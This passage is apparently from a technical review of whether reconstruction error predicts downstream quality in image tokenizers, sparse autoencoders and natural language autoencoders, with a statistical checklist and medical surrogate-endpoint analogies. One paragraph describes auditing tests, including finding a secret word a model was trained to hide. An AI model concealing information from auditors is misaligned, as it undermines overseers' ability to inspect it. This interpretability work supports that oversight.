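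Bubeck and colleagues suggest that medical images behave differently from natural ones because they vary less. Their evidence is a comparison with published results on natural images, which came from tokenizers with many different designs and training methods. Chalcroft's results show that using medical images does not guarantee a link between reconstruction and generation quality. A more cautious reading is that rFID can help shortlist quantisers of very different quality for a diffusion model that predicts continuous codes, but is much less useful for choosing between quantisers of similar quality, or for generators that predict discrete codes.

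### Training on features instead of pixels

Comparisons of published tokenizers mix the effects of many differences. In *FeaTok*, Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) mainly varied one thing, the target that the codes have to reconstruct. They trained two versions of a quantised tokenizer from each of four pretrained image encoders.

In the ordinary version, the pixel loss trains the encoder, the quantiser and the decoder. In FeaTok, a feature decoder learns to reconstruct the features that a frozen copy of the encoder computes for the image, averaged over four layers. A separate pixel decoder still learns to turn the codes into pixels, but its gradient stops before it reaches the codes, so only feature losses shape them. Every run used the same generator design and sampling settings.

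| Pretrained encoder | PSNR, pixel → feature target | rFID, pixel → feature target | gFID, pixel → feature target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 17.89 → 17.27 | 1.40 → 1.01 | 1.88 → 1.70 |
| SigLIP2 | 18.81 → 17.67 | 1.16 → 0.92 | 1.68 → 1.80 |
| DINOv2 | 20.04 → 17.50 | 0.85 → 0.93 | 1.76 → 1.63 |
| DINOv3 | 20.61 → 17.45 | 0.72 → 0.99 | 2.92 → 1.48 |

The feature target lowered PSNR for all four encoders but improved gFID for three of them. With DINOv3, MSE doubled and gFID halved. Picking the version with higher PSNR would have given the better gFID only with SigLIP2, and picking the one with lower rFID would have done so only with SigLIP.

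SigLIP2 did better with the feature target (1.62) once Zhang and colleagues also had the generator produce a code for the whole image before the codes for its patches. The pixel version had no such code, so the comparison isn't like for like. The choice of features also matters. When they built tokenizers on an MAE, the feature target raised gFID from 5.74 to 6.40, and both versions were far worse than those in the table.

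It is less clear why feature targets help. With SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, the feature target made the codes of neighbouring patches more dependent on each other, which should help a generator that predicts each patch from earlier ones. With SigLIP2, it made them less dependent, and gFID got worse. Codes that are easier to classify are not always easier to generate, since the feature target lowered linear probe accuracy for SigLIP and DINOv2 but improved their gFID.

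Chalcroft had less success with simple statistics of this kind. Across the nine discrete tokenizers, measures of how evenly the codes are used and how well one code predicts its neighbour had rank correlations between −0.20 and +0.17 with the best FID.

### One encoder for reading and generating

A model that both answers questions about images and generates them can use the same encoder for both tasks. Guo, Du and colleagues (*Visual Generation Tuning*, 2025) tested how a focus on reconstruction affects each task. They continued training the image encoder of a model that had been trained to answer questions about pictures, now as part of a tokenizer. One run used only reconstruction losses, and the other added a penalty for moving away from the encoder's original features.

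| | Reconstruction losses only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 26.26 | 23.95 |
| rFID | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| Text-to-image, GenEval | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Text-to-image, DPG-Bench | 65.67 | 66.90 |
| Image questions, MMBench | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Questions about text in images, TextVQA | 4.4 | 73.9 |

The run with worse reconstruction was better on every downstream score. The gains in generation were small and came from a single pair of runs, so chance could account for some of them. The difference in question answering is far too large to be chance, but it may come more from incompatibility than from lost information, because the language model had learned to read the encoder's original features and the unrestricted run changed them. Retraining the language model on the new features might recover some of the accuracy.

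Guo and colleagues added a second stage in which they froze the encoder and trained only the decoder and the layer that compresses the encoder's features. The resulting tokenizer had a PSNR of 26.67 and an rFID of 0.50, better than either run in the table, and the penalty had kept its encoder close to the original features. The two runs in the table therefore don't show that good reconstruction and good understanding are incompatible.

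Results from models that only read images also suggest that rFID is a poor guide. Zhao and colleagues passed satellite images, chest X-rays and photographs of text through eight tokenizers and gave the reconstructions to fixed task models. Since a lower rFID is supposed to be better, rFID should have a strongly negative correlation with task performance, but the correlation was +0.48 for satellite images, −0.18 for X-rays and +0.62 for text. On satellite images, the tokenizer with the worst rFID (168) had the best task score, 88.7 compared with 89.5 on the original images. Every rFID in this test was above 130, which may partly reflect a small number of test images, as FID tends to be too high in small samples. AvgIG had correlations with task performance above 0.9 in all three domains. Zhao and colleagues had trained one of the eight tokenizers to have a high AvgIG, and it had the best task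 score in all three domains.

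## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction error against usefulness for interpretation

Sparse autoencoders are meant to show what a language model represents internally as it processes text. Researchers can't directly score how well they do this, though they can score a generated image.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an activation, which every layer updates. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, an activation has 2,304 numbers. Researchers who build sparse autoencoders usually start from the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than this, each as its own direction in the space of activations, and that only a few are active on any one token. The autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form:

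h = ReLU(W<sub>E</sub>x + b<sub>E</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>D</sub>h + b<sub>D</sub>

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the activation, h is the code and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The code is longer than the activation, often 16,000 to 65,000 numbers, but nearly all of them are zero on any one token. Each number in the code is a latent with its own direction in the decoder. The reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by the latent's value. Ideally, one latent might be active only on text about cities and another only on French text.

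The loss adds the squared error, which favours accurate reconstruction, to λ times the sum of the latents' values, which favours a sparse code. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which λ is 1 and a single latent's value, h, must be 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Training minimises (1 − h)² + h, which gives h = ½, so the reconstruction is half the size it should be. Some newer designs, such as TopK, avoid this shrinkage by limiting the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps only the k largest. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per token, and researchers mostly work with values between 20 and 200.

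### Loss recovered

MSE does not depend on whether an error in the activation affects the language model's output. Loss recovered does:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H<sub>orig</sub> − H₀)

Each H is the language model's average loss when it predicts the next token. H<sub>orig</sub> is the loss of the unaltered model, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. If these were 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, loss recovered would be 7.6/8, or 95%. Zeros raise the loss so much that a reconstruction can score high and still make the model noticeably worse. In this invented example, the reconstruction lowers the model's typical probability for the correct next token by about a third.

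A perfect copy of the activation scores 100% on loss recovered but explains nothing, so researchers compare designs at equal sparsity. They plot loss recovered against L0 and prefer the design with the higher sparsity-fidelity curve. But sparse latents are not necessarily meaningful either. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving each one its own latent.

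A milder version of this problem, feature absorption, occurs in practice. Suppose "mammal" and "pig" are perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each concept activates both on the word "pig", for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It could instead learn one latent for pigs, pointing along the sum of the two directions, and another for every mammal except pigs. The reconstruction is identical, but only one latent is active, at √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Both the training loss and L0 improve, but the "mammal" latent now has an exception that a researcher would not expect.

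Designers have nevertheless judged progress largely by how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated design needed half as many active latents as the older design for comparable reconstruction. A blind comparison by human raters did not settle which design's latents were easier to interpret. Two years later, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) still assessed a new design mainly by reconstruction, sparsity and the share of latents that never activate.

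### What SAEBench measures

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so Karvonen and colleagues added seven indirect tests to loss recovered:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent from examples, then use the description to predict which new texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a linear classifier can detect a labelled concept from one to five latents |
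| Feature absorption | How much of a concept such as "starts with S" has leaked from its main latents into others |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some latents makes the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing the latents for gender corrects a profession classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses |
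| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms that class's classifier and spares the others |

In a comparison of over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens at once, had the best sparsity-fidelity curve below an L0 of about 100. Matryoshka autoencoders came fifth. Their latents are divided into nested groups, for example the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all 32,768, and training requires each group to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest group has to reconstruct every activation with few latents, which probably favours general concepts over narrow exceptions.

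At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Someone choosing by the curve would have picked BatchTopK instead. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but it worsened absorption for every design and SCR for most.

However, the basic ReLU autoencoder had the worst loss-recovered curve and also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Matryoshka's lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and its advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model.

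### An audit of the task measures

The evidence for Matryoshka's advantage depends on how reliable the measures behind it are. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, held that a good measure's scores should track true quality where that is known, improve as an autoencoder trains, stay the same when rerun, differ between autoencoders by more than the measure's random variation, and rank autoencoders the same way at different settings.

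| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | | | 14.2 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 4.2 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 3.5–3.9 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.039 | 1.1–1.6 |

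For the two middle columns, Chanin evaluated one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The smallest reliable difference between two autoencoders is 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores, and a smaller gap could easily be chance. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the average score. For the last column, Chanin trained four very different autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored snapshots of them at 28 points during training. Separation is the spread between the four autoencoders' average scores divided by the typical fluctuation in score from one snapshot to the next.

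The snapshots also showed some measures getting worse with training. TPP rose for all four autoencoders when the test removed ten latents, but fell for all four when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell for all four with 500 latents removed, and for both BatchTopK autoencoders with ten. Taken at face value, these declines would mean that training made the autoencoders worse.

To test the measures, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and defined true quality as how closely the decoder's directions match the real ones. The rank correlation with true quality was 0.49 to 0.87 for sparse probing with 16 latents, depending on the kind of concept, and −0.03 for TPP with ten latents. For SCR, it fell from 0.65 with ten latents to −0.64 with 500. Even with ten latents, an autoencoder built from the real features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35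 trained ones.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka led. The SCR result may still be informative, because SAEBench's main results remove 20 latents, and SCR still correlated positively with true quality at that setting. Matryoshka also led on sparse probing and RAVEL, which are more reliable measures, though sparse probing scores differed little between designs. The audit did not cover absorption, the fifth measure.

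### Steady scores for the wrong quantity

MSE separated the four autoencoders more than twice as clearly as the best task measure did, so it is precise, but this does not show that it measures what researchers want. Chanin rates the reconstruction measures as highly valid but gives no correlation with the known features to support the rating.

On artificial data, Chanin also measured how well each latent's activations coincided with those of its matching real feature. For four of the five designs, this got steadily worse as L0 rose. Reconstruction error normally falls as L0 rises, because the decoder can combine more directions, so choosing the sparsity level by MSE would have favoured latents that were active at the wrong times. The match between the directions of latents and real features held level or improved slightly as L0 rose.

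In another experiment, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many group sizes, from one to four, the training loss sampled at each step. Their ranking by MSE was the same for every seed, with one group size best. On SCR with ten latents removed, a different variant won for each seed. On sae-probes with five latents, the variant with two group sizes won for all three seeds. A developer who relied on MSE would therefore get a consistent answer that conflicts with the most reliable task measure. This is only weak evidence that the MSE choice was wrong, because one variant would win for all three seeds by chance about once in 16 tries, and no variant won consistently on sae-probes at the other settings.

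Chanin also found a fault that the better task measures do not detect. Shuffling the decoder's directions among the latents ruins the reconstruction, but sparse probing stayed at 0.86 and automated interpretability at 0.79 because both use only the encoder. RAVEL dropped from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR from 0.21 to zero. Reconstruction error would also reveal this fault, so it remains a useful check even for people who choose between working autoencoders by other means.

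### Comparisons with simple probes

Sparse probing needs labelled examples of a concept, and anyone who has those can train a classifier directly on the activations. Chanin summarises several studies that compared simple methods like this with sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that plain logistic regression beat classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, including when labels were scarce or noisy. Wu and colleagues found that prompting, or adding the difference between two average activations, changed a model's behaviour more effectively than an autoencoder's latents did. A Google DeepMind team reported similar results on a safety-related task. In SAEBench's RAVEL test, a supervised method scored 0.87, compared with about 0.70 for the two autoencoders Chanin tested.

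The classification results are unsurprising. The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about the label than the activation does. Better reconstruction might narrow the gap, but a classifier on the latents still can't be more accurate than an ideal classifier on the full activation. Sparse autoencoders are probably most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, and supervised benchmarks cannot test that.

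### When the code is written in English

The latents of a sparse autoencoder have no names, so researchers have to label them after training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead encoded activations as English text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, writes a short description of an activation, and another copy, the reconstructor, computes an activation from the description. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is accurate. Anthropic, which developed the method, explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so it treats a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

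For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this shows only that a description is enough to identify an activation. A false description would work equally well if the reconstructor had learned which activation goes with it.

Some of the descriptions do have real content. When Claude was partway through a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "mouse", turned both descriptions back into activations and used the difference between them to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

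Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited a publicly released verbaliser whose descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the same test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend on the gist of a description and very little on its details.

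Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, followed three open models through training. As reconstruction improved, another language model could extract more specific information from the descriptions. But unsupported claims and writing defects also increased, and an index combining the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These correlations come from successive points in the same training runs, where any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. In four released systems, between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the source text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description correctly indicated that the text gave a real name but offered three wrong ones. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, which can reflect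 expectations that the text does not state.

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to squared error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single prediction doesn't improve and the verbaliser gets no reward for the information. When Lek and colleagues instead trained the reconstructor to model the whole range of possible activations, the descriptions became similarly informative, with a smaller rise in unsupported claims and fewer writing defects.

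Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to what model auditors want to know. One task is to determine whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, and another is to identify a secret word that the model has learned to hide. Averaged over 12 training runs, every score improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the secret-word score kept rising for most of training. But scores declined on two other tests, which measured whether the descriptions revealed a book's historical period and the method the model used on a maths problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

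Training first made the descriptions useful, then began to erode some of that usefulness. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model under audit identified a book's period more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces information an auditor would want with information that helps reconstruction more. In an extreme case, a description would repeat the original text word for word. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, captured 64% of the variance. One of Bazzani and Mossing's verbalisers, which reads the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, captured about 80%. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version, but its scores on the auditing tests were no worse overall than the standard version's.

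## How to test whether a reconstruction metric tracks the task

Before choosing encoders by reconstruction error, a developer can check on a sample of models whether the error predicts performance on the task. This takes fewer full task runs than testing every candidate. The procedure below has seven steps, and the nine versions of TsLLM's encoder-decoder illustrate most of them. Every TsLLM correlation here is between error and accuracy, so a perfect proxy would have ρ = −1.

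### Step 1: correlate the two scores across a spread of models

Train models that cover the settings under consideration, measure the error and the task score of each, and compute Spearman's ρ. For the versions that Parker and colleagues built, with rank 1 for the lowest value in both columns:

| Version | Error rank | Accuracy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 1 | 3 | −2 |
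| Patch length 16 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| β = 1.0 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| 48 layers | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Baseline | 5.5 | 9 | −3.5 |
| 12 layers | 5.5 | 8 | −2.5 |
| Patch length 64 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| β = 1.8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Quantised code | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The squared differences add up to 136.5, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 136.5 / (9 × 80) = −0.14. (Two versions tie on error, but the exact formula for ties gives the same rounded value.)

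The next step is to recompute ρ with each model left out in turn. Without the quantised code, ρ is +0.23, and without the 64-reading patches it is +0.13. Leaving out either the plain autoencoder or the 16-reading patches gives −0.30, so the sign of the correlation depends on which model is left out. The quantised code belongs in the calculation only if a developer would seriously consider using it, and it is best to decide that before seeing the result.

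A bootstrap gives a margin of error for ρ. It draws nine models at random from the nine, allowing repeats, and computes ρ. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the values gives the range. This range is rough with so few models, because a draw contains about six different models on average and about a third of the draws contain no quantised code. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate range of −0.74 to +0.58, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong link in either direction. For a correlation near zero, the same formula gives a margin of about ±0.66 with nine models, ±0.36 with 30 and ±0.20 with 100.

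The bootstrap also assumes that the models are independent, which ten variants of one network are not. To address this, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, grouped 260 image encoders by architecture, code length and training objective, then resampled whole groups. They also corrected for testing many scores on many datasets, since some correlations will look significant by chance.

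Easy cases can also inflate a correlation. *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress* (2024) correlated scores with probe accuracy over the course of training, and excluding the untrained starting network could change the result a lot. Many scores differ between untrained and trained networks, but that difference doesn't help someone choose between trained ones.

### Step 2: measure how much accuracy varies at the same error

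Sort the models into narrow bins of reconstruction error and subtract the lowest accuracy in each bin from the highest:

spread(ε) = max A − min A, over models with error from ε to ε + Δε

Ghandikota applied this measure to the 586 masked autoencoders, using bins 0.01 wide. In TsLLM, only the baseline and the 12- and 48-layer versions share a bin of that width. Their spread is 1.0 point, about a quarter of the 4.1 points between the best and worst of all nine versions.

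The spread grows with the number of models in the bin, even if they are all equally good. If their scores differ only by random variation with standard deviation σ, the expected spread is 1.1σ for two models, 1.7σ for three and 3.1σ for ten. Ghandikota prefers the spread to the standard deviation because it is more stable when a bin holds few points, but the standard deviation makes crowded and sparse bins easier to compare.

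Ghandikota's bootstrap intervals for the sum of spread times bin width are narrower than a quarter of the estimate in eight of ten encoder-decoder combinations. But checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so a trustworthy interval would have to resample whole runs.

### Step 3: compare within one compression level

Suppose a developer trains three models with light compression and three with heavy compression:

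| | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 |
| Accuracies | 70%, 71%, 72% | 60%, 61%, 62% |

Within each compression level, higher error goes with higher accuracy (ρ = +1). Pooling all six results gives ρ = −0.54, which looks like evidence that lower error is better. Pooling can also hide a real link between lower error and higher accuracy. If the accuracies were 62%, 61% and 60% with light compression and 72%, 71% and 70% with heavy compression, lower error would go with higher accuracy within each level, but the pooled ρ would be +0.54. This could happen if heavy compression gives the task model shorter sequences that are easier to learn from.

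The remedy is to compute ρ separately in each level k, which has n<sub>k</sub> models, and average:

ρ<sub>within</sub> = Σ n<sub>k</sub>ρ<sub>k</sub> / Σ n<sub>k</sub>

Seven of the TsLLM versions have a patch length of 32, so they give the language model the same number of tokens. Across those seven, ρ is −0.05, so mixing patch lengths does not explain the weak overall link. For medical image tokenizers, Bubeck and colleagues report that reconstruction and generation quality remain linked within each dataset and compression level, which is much better evidence than a pooled figure.

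Splitting the models by compression level leaves few in each level, and with three models ρ can only be −1, −0.5, +0.5 or +1. It also removes comparisons between levels, which a developer needs when choosing a compression level. In that case both figures are worth having, because the pooled ρ includes differences between levels, while the within-level ρ compares only models at the same level.

### Step 4: calculate what the choice would cost

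A correlation weighs every pair of models equally, but a developer uses only one model. The selection loss is the best task score minus the score of the model with the lowest error:

loss = max A − A(model with lowest error)

For TsLLM, the plain autoencoder has the lowest error, so choosing by error loses 55.9 − 54.0 = 1.9 points. Picking one of the nine at random would lose 1.4 points on average, slightly less than choosing by error. The largest possible loss was 4.1 points.

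A developer might use reconstruction error to make a shortlist, run the task on each model in it and keep the most accurate one. Among the three models with the lowest errors (the plain autoencoder, the 16-reading patches and β = 1.0), the best accuracy is 55.5%, a loss of 0.4 points. A random shortlist of three also loses 0.4 points on average.

The measured selection loss tends to be too high, because the best of several noisy scores probably benefited from luck. If nine versions were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the best score would still beat the average by about 0.7 points. Retraining the apparent winner and the model with the lowest error with new random seeds, then calculating the loss from only the new runs, avoids this problem. The loss also depends on which candidates are compared. Without the plain autoencoder and the 16-reading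 patches, it would have been only 0.4 points.

### Step 5: reseed both scores

The size of a gap means little without the size of the random variation. The factor of 3.93 that Chanin uses for the smallest reliable difference comes from a short derivation. If one score has standard deviation σ across seeds, the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ². With σ estimated as s from five runs, the 95% threshold is

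t<sub>0.025, 4</sub> · s · √2 ≈ 3.93s

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. If σ were known exactly, the multiplier would be 2.77, so the rest is the price of estimating it from five runs. Averaging S seeds for each model changes the threshold to t<sub>0.025, 2S−2</sub> · s · √(2/S), or about 2.3s for three seeds and 1.5s for five. (Chanin prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which are lower than the formula gives.)

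If depth makes no real difference, TsLLM's versions with 12, 16 and 48 layers can serve as reseeds. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.51 points. Because that estimate comes from only three runs, the threshold is 3.1 points, and only the quantised code's deficit of 4.1 points exceeds it. If many more runs confirmed the standard deviation, the threshold for comparing single runs would drop to 1.4 points, and the losses of both patch lengths and the plain autoencoder would also exceed it. So a few extra seeds per version would probably show whether the selection loss of 1.9 points is real.

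Random variation also pulls a correlation towards zero. Roughly,

ρ<sub>observed</sub> ≈ ρ<sub>true</sub> · √(r<sub>E</sub> r<sub>A</sub>)

where r<sub>E</sub> and r<sub>A</sub> are the shares of the variance in error and in accuracy that do not come from the seed. For TsLLM's accuracy, the share is about 85%, and the errors seem to vary hardly at all between runs. Even a perfect proxy would then show a correlation of about −0.92, so seed noise can't explain the −0.14.

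Reseeding only the evaluation is a common shortcut that misses the variation between training runs. Chalcroft retrained the 1,024-code tokenizers and their generators with three seeds, and found that only four of nine differences between pairs of quantisers exceeded three standard deviations. One of those four was a reversal, in which the generator determined whether LFQ or FSQ was better.

### Step 6: push the proxy harder

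A correlation between reconstruction error and downstream accuracy describes models that nobody has yet chosen for their low reconstruction error, so it may not hold once people choose models that way. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control, and people now apply Goodhart's law to the same problem in other fields.

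Part of the effect is plain arithmetic. Suppose a proxy score P is the true quality T plus unrelated noise N, all bell-shaped with mean zero. Then the expected quality of a model with score P is

E[T | P] = P · var(T) / (var(T) + var(N))

If the two variances are equal, a model that scores two points above the mean is on average only one point better than the mean. The benefit of this kind of selection is smaller than the score suggests, but choosing the highest P is still the best policy. A relationship that holds in the ordinary range but reverses at the extremes is a more serious problem.

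To look for a reversal, take a setting that lowers the error, change it in steps well past the usual value, and record the gain in task score at each step. TsLLM's penalty on information gives four points:

| Penalty | Error | Accuracy | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1.8 | 0.367 | 55.3% | |
| β = 1.5 (baseline) | 0.217 | 55.9% | +0.6 |
| β = 1.0 | 0.173 | 55.5% | −0.4 |
| None (plain autoencoder) | 0.005 | 54.0% | −1.5 |

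Accuracy rises and then drops while the reconstruction error keeps falling. The first two changes in accuracy are within the likely noise, and only the last suggests that reducing the error too far does harm.

A test of one way of lowering reconstruction error is little evidence about another. Changing β moderately might be a safe way to lower the error even if training longer is not, as with the plain autoencoders that Medina Moreira and colleagues trained on photographs. A developer therefore has to test each method the project will use.

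### Step 7: use data with known structure

On natural data nobody knows what a good code should contain. With synthetic data, the developer chooses the hidden factors z, and can measure how well a simple regression recovers each one from the code:

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here ẑ is the regression's prediction on new examples and z̄ is the factor's average value. One then checks whether the proxy improves when R² does.

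*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) did this with images that depend on three factors, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its total intensity. Kakati trained the encoders with LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method from *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025). One term of its loss pulls together the codes of different views of an image, and another pushes the codes towards a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Kakati used two views that shared all three factors and differed only in random graininess.

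In nine of ten runs, the average R² of the three factors rose, then dropped sharply and never returned to its peak, while the training loss kept falling. Nonlinear probes also showed the drop. Most of what the encoders lost was a single combination of the three factors. A masked autoencoder trained on the same images for the same time did not decline in any of ten runs, so the reconstruction objective was more dependable on these data.

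However, the result can depend on the synthetic data. No run declined when Kakati made the images less grainy. With one distribution of shapes, declines were uncommon within 300 epochs, but every run that continued to 1,000 epochs declined. Chanin's audit found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, where the rank correlation between one task measure and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the synthetic data. It is therefore safer to use several synthetic datasets and include an encoder built from the true factors, which should score best, and one with random weights, which should score worst.

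### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers, who have dealt with proxies for longer, often measure a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure or tumour size because a trial may need years to count deaths. A treatment can improve a surrogate and still harm patients. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress them. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 given placebo.

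Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, proposed in 1989 that a valid surrogate should allow a test of the treatment's effect on the surrogate to double as a test of its effect on the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is related to the true outcome.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

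With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, the last condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For an encoder-decoder, Z is the design, S the reconstruction error and T the task score. The condition then requires that two designs with the same error have the same accuracy, which the spread in Step 2 measures. TsLLM seems to violate this condition, because a patch length of 16 and a β of 1.0 lower the error to similar values, 0.151 and 0.173, but the accuracies differ by 1.4 points.

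This condition is hard to confirm because it requires evidence that an effect is absent, and a study can pass just because it is too small to detect the effect. The criteria also apply to one treatment at a time, whereas a developer wants to know whether reconstruction error will predict downstream accuracy for the next design.

Trial-level association is closer to that need. In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed using a regression across many trials to measure how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. They reported the R² of this regression separately from the association across individual patients. If each TsLLM version's difference from the baseline counts as a small trial, R² is 0.13, or 0.05 without the quantised code. Reconstruction error fell or stayed the same in five of the eight comparisons, but accuracy fell in all eight. The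 comparisons share one baseline, so a lucky baseline would affect them all. Clinical trials each have their own control group, and a developer could do the same by training a new baseline for each comparison.

The distinction between patients and trials also applies here, with inputs in place of patients and encoders in place of trials. A model may answer more questions correctly about ECGs that its decoder reconstructs accurately, perhaps because those recordings are cleaner, but this association across inputs would not show that an encoder with lower error gives better answers. Just as a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another, reconstruction error may be a good guide for choosing network size but a poor one for choosing patch length.

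Randomisation matters less here than in clinical trials. Trials randomise because each patient usually gets only one treatment, but a developer can run every design on the same inputs and repeat the training. The number of designs limits the evidence, so a test set of 40,000 questions doesn't make up for having only nine encoders.

### Cheaper stand-ins for the full task

If reconstruction error fails the test, a developer may still be able to avoid the full task run. The closest substitute is a small-scale run of the same task. Parker and colleagues, for example, compared their encoders in a reduced setup. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, each of those runs used less than a hundredth of the compute needed to train the full TsLLM.

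For the quantised code, the small run correctly predicted the direction of the change in accuracy but underestimated the loss with the 360-million-parameter model. This test compared only one pair of encoders, and neither model size is close to seven billion parameters. A better check would be to run three or four encoders at full scale, including one that did badly in the small run, and see whether they rank in the same order.

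A small run is less reliable if it uses a different kind of model from the final generator. Chalcroft's best quantiser changed with the generator, so a MaskGIT run would be a risky way to choose a tokenizer for D3PM. GAR-FID, which closely predicted image quality in Fang and colleagues' work, avoids this problem by using the actual generator, but this means it saves little compute.

*Linear probes* cost much less, although they need labels. Arputharaj and colleagues used a version that requires no gradual training. With the codes in a matrix X and the class labels in Y, the weights are

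W = (XᵀX + λI)<sup>−1</sup>XᵀY

where λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. A probe is an imperfect predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning. *Lorentz symmetry in self-supervised representation learning* (2026) compared the two and found that they correlate, but not one-to-one. Its fine-tuning started by training the linear classifier alone until it converged, and only then unfroze the encoder.

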